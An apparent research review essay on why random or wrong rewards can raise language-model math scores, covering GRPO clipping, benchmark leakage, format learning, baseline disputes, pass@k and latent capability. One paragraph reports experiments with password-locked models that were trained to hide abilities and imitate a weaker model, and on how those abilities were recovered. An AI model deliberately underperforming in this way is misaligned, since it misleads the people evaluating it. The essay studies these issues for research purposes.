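It is still puzzling that rewarding responses by coin flip should make code more common. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so the advantages in a group add up to zero. Because the coin flip does not depend on the response, every response has an expected advantage of zero. This holds even if most of the sampled responses are correct, since most of the unrewarded responses are then correct too, and the update makes those less likely. The covariance between reward and quality is also zero, so the reweighting formula would predict no change in quality on average.

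Shao and colleagues think that the direction comes from *clipping*, the part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a probability. In their runs the algorithm made eight updates on each batch of responses. At each update it computes, for every token,

ratio = token's current probability / its probability when the response was sampled

With a limit of 0.2, the algorithm ignores a positive advantage once the ratio has risen above 1.2, and a negative advantage once it has fallen below 0.8. Random rewards produce upward and downward pushes that cancel on average, but outside these limits only one kind is left:

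| Ratio | Pushes that remain | Average push with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | upward only | +μ |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | both | 0 |
| above 1.2 | downward only | −μ |

Here μ is the probability of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of a positive advantage.

Clipping therefore tends to pull a token's probability back towards where it started, but the pull is uneven. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so it is pulled back only if it falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 is pulled back if it rises above 0.024 or falls below 0.016. Over many batches, this could make likely tokens even more likely and so strengthen the model's habits. This would happen in any model, but it would improve the answers only if the habits were good.

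Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping. With clipping on, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points, and the average probability of the sampled tokens rose. When they removed clipping, that average stayed roughly constant, and they saw no robust improvement over 650 steps. However, two of their three ways of removing it cut the updates per batch from eight to one, so the model had far fewer chances to change in those runs. The third only switched clipping off, and its results varied widely from run to run, with some runs reaching high accuracy.

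Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the abstract of the February 2026 version, they give clipping as the explanation, though it had already been seriously challenged by then.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward experiment several times with the same model, training questions and settings. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. *Entropy*, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, fell with clipping, as expected if the model was increasingly favoring outputs it already tended to produce. Entropy rose without clipping, and accuracy could improve in either case.

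They also argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter. Using the settings of their own runs, they calculate that the ordinary pushes are at least 17 times as large on average. This comparison of sizes is less convincing than the runs themselves and can't settle the question, because the ordinary pushes point in random directions and largely cancel. If the clipping pushes were a seventeenth of the size but always pointed the same way, they would add up to as much as the random ones after about 290 updates. A run of 300 steps has about 2,400 updates. The real clipping pushes may well be smaller and less consistent than that.

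Shao and colleagues saw improvement in some of their own runs without clipping, so clipping is evidently not necessary for a gain. Their averages suggest that it could still make one more likely. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) also reports gains without clipping, but with a reward for the format and length of responses. That reward favours some responses over others, so it can push the model towards them without clipping.

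### Leaked test questions

Qwen may also have already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and let them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, while Llama answered 2.4%. In one case, the related Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it.

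On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models, neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama could reproduce the rest of any problem when given its first 60%. Qwen's accuracy on the incomplete problems dropped to 2.0%. Qwen also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none of the AIME 2025 ones, which fits the large gains from spurious rewards on AIME 2024 and the small gains on AIME 2025.

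This is strong evidence that MATH500 leaked into Qwen's training data. It does not by itself show that leakage caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, so that the model cannot have seen them before. Exact answers often have many decimals, and a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. For the accurate signal they therefore used

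reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A response earns more the closer it comes.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, in separate experiments with 5-step and 10-step calculations. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and the gains were marginal at most, fading on the 10-step problems. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage, rather than Qwen's mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH500.

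The conclusion seems too strong, because the two tests differ in more than leakage. MATH500 covers algebra, geometry and other topics, and a model can do better on it by choosing a better approach. In a long arithmetic expression, the approach is obvious and the difficulty is calculating accurately, so a change of habit may help less. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems change, which memorized final answers could not explain. When they reworded the problems, though, the model stopped using code.

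Wu and colleagues also rely on clipping to explain how random rewards would lead a model to produce memorized answers. They argue that the leaked answers already had high probabilities and that clipping raised those probabilities further, so the doubts about clipping also apply to this part of their account.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. As Qwen trained on incorrect labels, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH500 questions but rose on the full text of the questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers then copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the base model, one layer at a time, to see how much of the improvement carried over. Much of it did for layers up to 20, but much less did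 at layer 21. They infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of stored answers. By strengthening or weakening certain neurons in this part of the network, they could raise or lower the model's accuracy on leaked tests.

These experiments show that a particular part of the network matters for the gain, but they are weaker evidence that this part stores answers. Yan and colleagues classified a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include both questions the model had memorized and questions it now solved by a better method. They also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, where the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, so even on their account, memory does not explain every improvement.

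### Model strength

Chen and colleagues think that what matters is how often a model is already right. Suppose that n of the G responses in a group are correct, and measure each reward relative to the group's mean. With an answer key, the correct responses together receive n(1 − n/G). With coin flips they usually receive a different amount, and Chen and colleagues call the shortfall the damage from *reward misalignment*:

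expected damage = n(G − n) / G

variance of the damage = n(G − n) / 4G

In a group of 16 responses, the expected damage is 4 when 8 are correct, 3 when 12 are correct, and 0.94 when 15 are correct. The variance falls in the same proportion, which would explain why they saw smoother training in more accurate models. They also prove that, as accuracy rises above one half, a smaller share of the damage comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right ones. They conclude that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards.

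But the expected damage equals what the answer key would have given to the correct responses, so on average coin flips cancel all of the useful signal, however strong the model is. The formula is symmetrical, so the expected damage is the same for a group with 4 correct responses out of 16 as for a group with 12. The formula may explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but it does not explain why they would improve it.

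Their experiments support the link between a model's strength and its gains from random rewards better than the formula does. They trained a version of Llama that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping, which prevented the breakdown. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions from past AIME contests, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models made early gains on the same questions.

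The Llama result shows that the effect is not confined to Qwen. Chen and colleagues say it also rules out leakage as the explanation, but a test with leaked questions cannot do that, and they report that both the original Llama model and its R1 teacher show signs of contamination on MATH500.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point, using random rewards to probe what a model could learn to do. Some OLMo 2 checkpoints improved on newly generated arithmetic problems, where leaked answers could not have helped. Mao, Yu and colleagues also trained two checkpoints from different stages of OLMo 2's development on identical responses with identical random rewards. In one comparison, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The damage described by Chen and colleagues depends only on the responses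 and their rewards, so it was the same for both, and the difference must have come from the checkpoints. The later checkpoint began with an accuracy of only 13.5%, so a model does not have to be right most of the time to gain from random rewards.

### What remains disputed

The rival explanations undermine different premises of the argument from improvement. If Qwen recalled leaked answers, premise 1 is false. If it came to rely more on a method it already used well, it did get better, but premise 2 is false.

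The two explanations may overlap. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's answers to incomplete problems often came with coherent reasoning and even valid Python code. They suspect that its training data included benchmark problems together with worked solutions. In that case, writing code could help the model solve new problems and also help it recall memorized solutions to ones it saw in training. Forcing the model to begin with Python would raise its score either way, so that experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations. No one has shown how much of the 21.4 points comes from each.

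Researchers also disagree about how reliably random rewards work. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. A single result can mislead, as Mao and colleagues' runs show. When they trained the later OLMo 2 checkpoint on responses from the earlier one, the score rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. For a control with random rewards, the average and spread over many runs are therefore much more informative than the best result. Resolving the dispute over clipping likewise requires many runs with and without it, the same number of updates in each, and test questions that the model cannot have seen.

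## Learning the form of an answer

A mathematics score depends on the grader as well as on the model. The grader is usually a short program that searches each response for a final answer, often inside a box made with a LaTeX command. If a correct answer is somewhere else, the grader may mark it wrong. *Format learning* is learning the expected form of an answer rather than how to find it. For example, a model may learn to put its answer in the box or to stop writing once it has answered.

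Suppose a base model solves 60 of 100 questions but puts only 45 of those answers where the grader checks, so it scores 45%. After training, it solves the same 60 questions but puts 57 of the answers in the right place, and its score rises to 57%. A grader that found answers anywhere in the response would have given it 60% both times.

Many training signals can teach a model to box its answers, because the overseer often uses the same kind of program as the grader. A response with no box then gets no reward, whatever it says. A boxed response always gets a format reward, gets a reward from an answer key if the answer is correct, and sometimes gets a reward from wrong labels. Boxed responses get more reward on average under each signal, so training makes boxes more common. This gain may be useful to a developer whose software reads the box, but it is not evidence that the overseer can tell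 right answers from wrong ones.

*Elicitation*, by contrast, brings out a capability the model already had. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B switched from words to code, it solved problems it had been getting wrong, and its earlier responses did not contain the correct answers for any grader to find. Since a better prompt can sometimes replace training in either case, regrading the same responses with a more flexible program is a better way to distinguish elicitation from learning the form of an answer. Regrading can only recover answers that were already in the responses but misplaced. Some cases remain unclear, such as a response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer.

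### Grading the same responses twice

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, used this method on pairs of released models. Each pair was a base model and a version that other researchers had trained from it with RLVR, mostly on mathematics. Lyu gave both models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and graded the responses with programs copied from public code. Lyu then regraded them with a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer inside or outside the box.

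format gain = gain under the public program − gain under the flexible program

format share = format gain / gain under the public program

On 500 science questions, a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points when scored by a program that reads only the box. It gained 9.8 points when the flexible program scored the same responses, so the format gain was 20.8 points, a format share of 68%. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the box-only program and 4.0 with the flexible one, a format share of 82%. The share was 77% when language models, rather than the flexible program, read a sample of the responses. The base models had mostly stated their answers in ordinary sentences, while the trained models used the box more often. The format share was still 79% when the prompt included a request for the box.

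The reported gain varied greatly with the program. On the same 500 questions, a public program that also reads letters outside the box measured a gain of only 1.0 point, and another, which looks for a line starting with "Answer:", measured a loss of 1.8 points. The flexible program missed some of the base model's answers here, so even 9.8 points is probably too high.

Format gain is not always this large. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, the format share was 2%, with a wide uncertainty range (−18.5% to 19.9%). That base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. On free-form mathematics questions, base and trained models both boxed 96 to 97% of the answers that the flexible program could read, and there was almost no format gain with programs that read the box. Lyu chose the prompts and applied box-reading programs to tests on which the developers had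 not used them, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published result.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and tracked two measures of accuracy during training. Strict accuracy requires the correct answer inside a set wrapper, while lenient accuracy ignores the wrapper. A short run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of responses with the wrapper from 9.2% to 53.3%, but lenient accuracy changed much less.

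Adding certain features to the base model's activations produced almost the same effect without training. These were features that training had strengthened, and they mostly corresponded to arithmetic operators, mathematical delimiters and breaks between steps. Adding them raised strict accuracy to 19.2% and use of the wrapper to 60.0%.

Over another 2,000 training steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that the model was now solving more problems. The size of this gain is quite uncertain, because all these percentages are consistent with a test of only 120 questions, on which the gain would be 13 questions. A researcher who looked only at the early rise in strict accuracy would have learned mainly about the model's formatting.

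### Disputed starting scores

If researchers test the base model badly, the improvement they see after training may only make up for a problem with the test. In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this criticism of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the papers' starting scores with the Qwen developers' figures or with standardized tests, and found that most of the papers had significantly under-reported the base models' scores. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the standardized score was about 64%, compared with 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model did in a better test.

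Chandak and colleagues suggest several causes, including the prompt, the program that extracts the answer, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the outputs are) and the limit on response length. They argue that fixing these could produce the same improvement without changing the model's weights. They acknowledge that some of the Qwen developers' scores came from prompts with solved examples, so the comparison is not fully fair to models tested without them. But they think that training should at least beat a method as simple as adding solved examples to the prompt if it is supposed to improve reasoning.

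A reader commented on the essay that a better test might raise the scores of trained and untrained models alike by 15 points, leaving the gain from training unchanged. Testing both in the same way would show whether this is true. The authors agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. Their main point was that if different test settings can raise accuracy, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning has improved reasoning.

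The objection was reasonable, but a uniform increase of 15 points does not fit the available evidence very well. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reported the 64% figure in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, after retesting many models under standardized conditions. They also tested three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, and these scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. Shao and colleagues' run with the answer key ended within that range, at 78.5%, and another 15 points would have taken it above 93%. The comparison is only indirect because these are different trained models.

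Shao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several prompts, using each for both training and testing. With three of the prompts, the model's accuracy started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, but was similar after training. A better prompt therefore seems to raise the starting score much more than the final one.

This leaves a gain of 12 to 15 points for the three models that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested, which is substantial but only about half of the 29.1 points that Shao and colleagues reported for the answer key. The format reward looks much worse by this standard, because its 13.8-point gain took the model to 63.2%, about what it would have scored with a better prompt and no training.

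### Placeholder text as a prompt

Shao and colleagues prompted the untrained model with placeholder Latin and no instructions about mathematics or the form of the answer. Its accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 19.4 points, more than with any of the sensible prompts they tried.

The table compares it with the others. The last column is accuracy divided by the share of responses in which the grader could read an answer.

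| Prompt | Accuracy | Readable answers | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| Prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Placeholder Latin | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt, which asks for the answer in a fixed closing sentence, produced the largest number of readable answers. If accuracy among readable answers had stayed at its default level, the additional readable answers would account for about 9 of the 12 points gained with this prompt. By the same calculation, additional readable answers would account for only about 3 of the 19.4 points gained with the placeholder text. Even if all of those additional answers had been correct, they would have contributed only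 5.2 points.

Format therefore probably does not explain most of the placeholder's effect. The text seems to change how the model works on the problems, which would make this a case of elicitation, but it is unclear why. Shao and colleagues note that other randomly chosen passages do not always help.

*Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for irrelevant prompts that improve performance. On four models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the prompts it found performed about as well as standard prompting methods, and sometimes better, when averaged over seven benchmarks. Because such a search keeps the prompts that score well, the choice of prompt can carry information about the task even when the prompt's words are unrelated to it.

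### Wrong labels in earlier research

Researchers had seen models improve with wrong labels well before the work on spurious rewards. In *in-context learning*, a model receives a few solved examples in its prompt and then answers a new question, with no change to its weights. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in these examples with random ones usually reduced performance only a little. A glowing film review labelled "negative" still shows the model that the inputs are reviews and that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". The effect depends on the model, however. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that large models could follow reversed labels that smaller ones largely ignored.

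Kung and Peng (2023) found something similar when they trained the weights. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, models trained on task instructions with misleading examples, which paired inputs with wrong outputs, performed about as well as models trained on the original instructions. With little training data, instruction tuning reached 43% on new classification tasks, compared with 30% for the untuned model. But random guessing among the permitted answers reached 42.6%, so the tuned model may have learned little more than which answers were allowed.

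*LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) generalized this idea, proposing that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in its first training on text, and that later training mainly teaches it which style of response to use. The researchers used only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses for the later training of a 65-billion-parameter model, and human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The result shows that a small number of examples can be enough, but because those examples were good, it is only weak evidence about whether wrong ones would have worked.

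Rewards in a prompt follow the same pattern. Kwon, Koh and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026) that earlier attempts in the prompt helped a model about as much with reversed, random or missing rewards as with true ones. They then tested six models on programming tasks, keeping the earlier attempts fixed and changing only the rewards. Of 360 combinations of task and model, 147 improved when the prompt included attempts with their true rewards. True rewards worked better than both random and reversed ones in only 14 of these 147. Ties counted against the true rewards, so the figure of 14 is somewhat hard to interpret.

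The models did respond to rewards, but weakly. Showing one model an attempt without a reward made it more likely to repeat that attempt. Adding a reward, whether true or reversed, changed this likelihood by at most about 14% as much as showing the attempt did. Reordering the lines of the earlier programs, or inserting errors that stopped them from running, barely changed performance. Showing attempts at a different task, however, cut the average score on one programming benchmark from about 0.25 to 0.12. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model uses the general form of relevant attempts more than their correctness. They did not test very large models or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in a prompt.

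### Two baselines for a training gain

Researchers can find out how much of a training gain comes only from learning the form of an answer by comparing the trained model with two baselines. One is the same base model trained with a reward for format alone. The other is the untrained base model with a good prompt and a flexible grader. Researchers should choose the prompt on separate questions, because picking the best of many prompts on the test would inflate this baseline's score. They should also give the trained model an equally good prompt.

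Shao and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The model scored 63.2% after training with the format reward and 68.8% with the best of their five prompts.

| Training reward | Final accuracy | Points above the format reward | Points above the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.5% | 15.3 | 9.7 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 13.3 | 7.7 |
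| Incorrect labels | 73.5% | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Random | 70.8% | 7.6 | 2.0 |

The random reward's advantage over the best prompt is within the noise. Correct labels clearly beat both baselines, so learning the form of an answer cannot explain their whole gain. The incorrect labels also clearly beat the format reward. They may have beaten the best prompt too, but chance could account for much of that 4.7-point difference. (In other experiments with label noise, wrong labels did no better than a format reward.) A gain beyond both baselines is therefore good evidence that something other than the form of the answers has changed, but not that the labels were right.

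The format reward is also an imperfect measure of format learning. Much of the gain it produced in Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably came from more frequent use of code, so subtracting that gain removes some elicitation of existing abilities along with the format learning. The remaining gain could still come partly from other abilities the base model already had, and neither baseline can separate those from abilities it learned during training.

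## Latent capability: drawing out what a model could already do

A *latent capability* is something a model can do but does not reliably do under its present prompt and weights. Elicitation brings out a latent capability, while teaching gives the model an ability it lacked. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so in a strict sense any model can already write the solution to any problem. A useful definition therefore has to specify how much help is allowed, such as a better prompt, 256 attempts at each question, or a short training run whose signal contains no information about the answers. A capability is latent if the model shows it with that help. The same improvement can count as teaching if little help is allowed and as elicitation if more is allowed.

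Counting the information that training adds does not show whether a model already had a capability either. Mao and colleagues point out that a mathematical question already determines its answer, so the answer adds no information in the information-theoretic sense. Training changes whether the model can compute the answer from the question.

### How much the signal has to contain

Suppose a base model solves equations by two methods. It uses the first on 20% of its attempts and gets 90% of those right. It uses the second on the other 80% and gets 30% of those right, so its overall accuracy is 42%. The overseer cannot solve equations, but it recognises the first method and rewards every response that uses it. If training raises the first method's share to 95%, accuracy rises to 87%.

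The overseer contributed only a preference for one method, which the model could already carry out. If a researcher asked this overseer to grade the trained model's answers, it would accept every answer reached by that method, including the one in ten that is wrong. If the base model had been unable to use either method, the same improvement would have been much harder to explain without an overseer that could solve equations.

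Training on a single example, a method Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes close to this in practice. Shao and colleagues report that it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 for the full answer key. The only mathematics in the signal was the answer to one question, which cannot include what the model needed for 500 others. Format does not explain the whole gain, because the final accuracy of 75.4% is 12.2 points higher than with the format reward and 6.6 higher than with the best prompt. The one label was correct, but the gain is not evidence that whoever supplied it could have labelled a second question correctly.

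In an older experiment, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models by training them to show those abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers therefore knew the abilities were there when they tried to recover them without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough, and reinforcement learning often worked too. Poorer demonstrations could recover some of the lost performance, but less reliably. Training on one hidden ability could also recover others that the demonstrations did not cover, so the demonstrations cannot have taught those. The password training may be easier to undo than whatever keeps an ordinary model from using what it knows, so the experiment shows that this kind of elicitation is possible, but not how common it is.

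### The pass@k test

If training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the base model should catch up when it has enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base and trained models at large k. For each problem they drew n responses, counted the number c that were correct, and estimated

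pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all wrong. With one correct response among four, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. All results are percentages.

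| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 450 steps, the model was almost three times as accurate on a single attempt at the Omni-MATH problems, but the share it solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by 5.2 percentage points. At 150 steps, the differences in pass@256 were small and went in both directions, so most of the loss came from training beyond that point.

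Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones with enough attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. A model trained on worked solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, however, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Those solutions could contain methods the model did not have, whereas a reward of 0 or 1 only selects among responses the model has already written.

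Du and colleagues found the same pattern on individual problems. They took 29 school-level word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved every problem at least once, with an average accuracy of 23.5%.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model, because the base model assigned low perplexity to the trained model's responses. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens. If a 1,000-token response contains one step that the base model would take once in a million attempts, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but makes the whole response about a million times less likely. That step may also be the one that solves the problem.

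### Replies to the test

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k. Answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of them within 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for AIME. To account for this, they checked the reasoning by hand for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 (leaving out an ambiguous case) and 4 of 6. Base models evidently find real solutions to hard problems, but a dozen AIME cases are too few to show that they find more of them than trained models do. Guessing affects the programming results less, since a guess rarely passes a set of unit tests.

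A fall in pass@256 may also hide new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if one response in a group of eight is correct, this suggests a success rate of about 1 in 8, which already puts pass@256 for that problem at almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can hardly raise that figure, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries and so leave it unable to solve other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

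During this training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it stopped solving a larger number. However, a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of yielding no success in 256 attempts, so some problems would seem to become solvable even if one sampled the same model twice. Chen, Zheng and colleagues have better evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight responses had failed so far, and this raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. That result is hard to explain if training can only reweight solutions that were already within reach.

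On some tasks the base model does not catch up within the number of attempts tested. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that translates descriptions of programs into formal conditions that a computer can check. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of about 300 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% before. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and missed only one that the earlier version solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. The paper also cites work by Liu and others in which prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the set of solvable problems most where the starting model was weak.

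A further reply is that training can build new skills from old ones. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes how Yuan and colleagues taught a model separate functions f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning taught it the combination, and the new skill carried over to other settings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build reasoning paths that the base model lacked.

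The two camps can describe the same event differently. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently. It solves the problem about 4 times in 100,000 and has less than a 1% chance of solving it in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time and almost certainly within 256 attempts. This training can be described as only making the model more reliable at steps it could already do or, by the pass@k test, as giving it a new ability.

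Researchers still disagreed in late 2026 about whether training creates new abilities or draws out existing ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training made a 14-billion-parameter model more reliable but enabled it to solve essentially no new problems. Its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 on 30 problems, a difference of one problem. In contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that became associated with reasoning only during training, and presents them as direct evidence of new abilities. But these features could have existed before training and only come into use during it.

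*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Qu distinguishes three cases. If the model already produces complete solutions, training amplifies them. If it has the separate skills but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination, provided that complete solutions occur often enough to earn a reward. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. This account seems to fit the evidence better than either general claim. Most of that evidence comes from models with no more than 32 billion parameters, a few hundred attempts per problem and training runs far shorter than those of the leading AI companies, so it does not show what those companies' training can or cannot teach.

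### Random rewards at different stages of development

Pass@k measures what a model can do without further training. Mao and colleagues propose a different measure called *reachability*, the highest expected score that any permitted training procedure can achieve from a given checkpoint within a fixed budget. The researcher chooses which procedures to permit, and excluding those that use correct answers ensures that training cannot teach the model which answers are right. Coin-flip rewards meet this condition. Mao and colleagues prove that replacing the answer checker with any other would leave the distribution of possible training runs unchanged, because nothing in the training depends on it. The average gain from random rewards is therefore a lower bound on how much the model can improve without feedback on correctness.

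They applied this to 37 checkpoints that the Allen Institute had saved while developing its 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Of these, 25 came from pre-training on a broad collection of text and 12 from *mid-training*, a later phase that used selected material, including mathematics problems like those in the test. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems, four times with correct rewards and eight times with random ones. The table shows the checkpoints they chose to illustrate three stages.

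| Stage | Text seen so far | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 points | +26.8 points |

The model's starting accuracy was a poor predictor of how much training with rewards could improve it. Accuracy was 3.5% after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, but correct rewards raised the earlier checkpoint to 5.3% on average and 8.5% in its best run, and the later one to 31.1% on average and 55% in its best run. The stage at which correct rewards help also depends on the task. At 462 billion tokens, they raised accuracy to about 97% on questions that required looking up facts in the prompt, but hardly improved arithmetic.

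The argument from improvement is strongest at the receptive stage. In training that started from the end of pre-training, all four runs with correct rewards finished above 60%, and no run with random rewards finished above 13%. A large gain from this checkpoint would be good evidence that a signal was not random. In training that started early in mid-training, four of the eight runs with random rewards finished between 59% and 77.5%, so a score in that range would be much weaker evidence.

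The third stage is less distinct than the table suggests. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The average over all 12 was about 3.7 points, slightly less than at the last checkpoint of pre-training. The spread of outcomes clearly changed, however. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pre-training checkpoints ended at 50% or more, but 15 of the 96 from mid-training did. All 15 fall below 50% if the grader accepts only answers in the requested format, so these models had mostly not learned that format.

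### Identical responses and meaningless questions

Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from early in mid-training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. Each checkpoint wrote one of the two sets of responses. The table gives averages over 16 runs, and its last column uses an alternative grading rule that ignores anything a model writes after it starts inventing a new question.

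| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Mean gain | Accuracy under the alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | +0.6 points | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | +4.5 points | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | +2.9 points | 41.5% → 21.2% |
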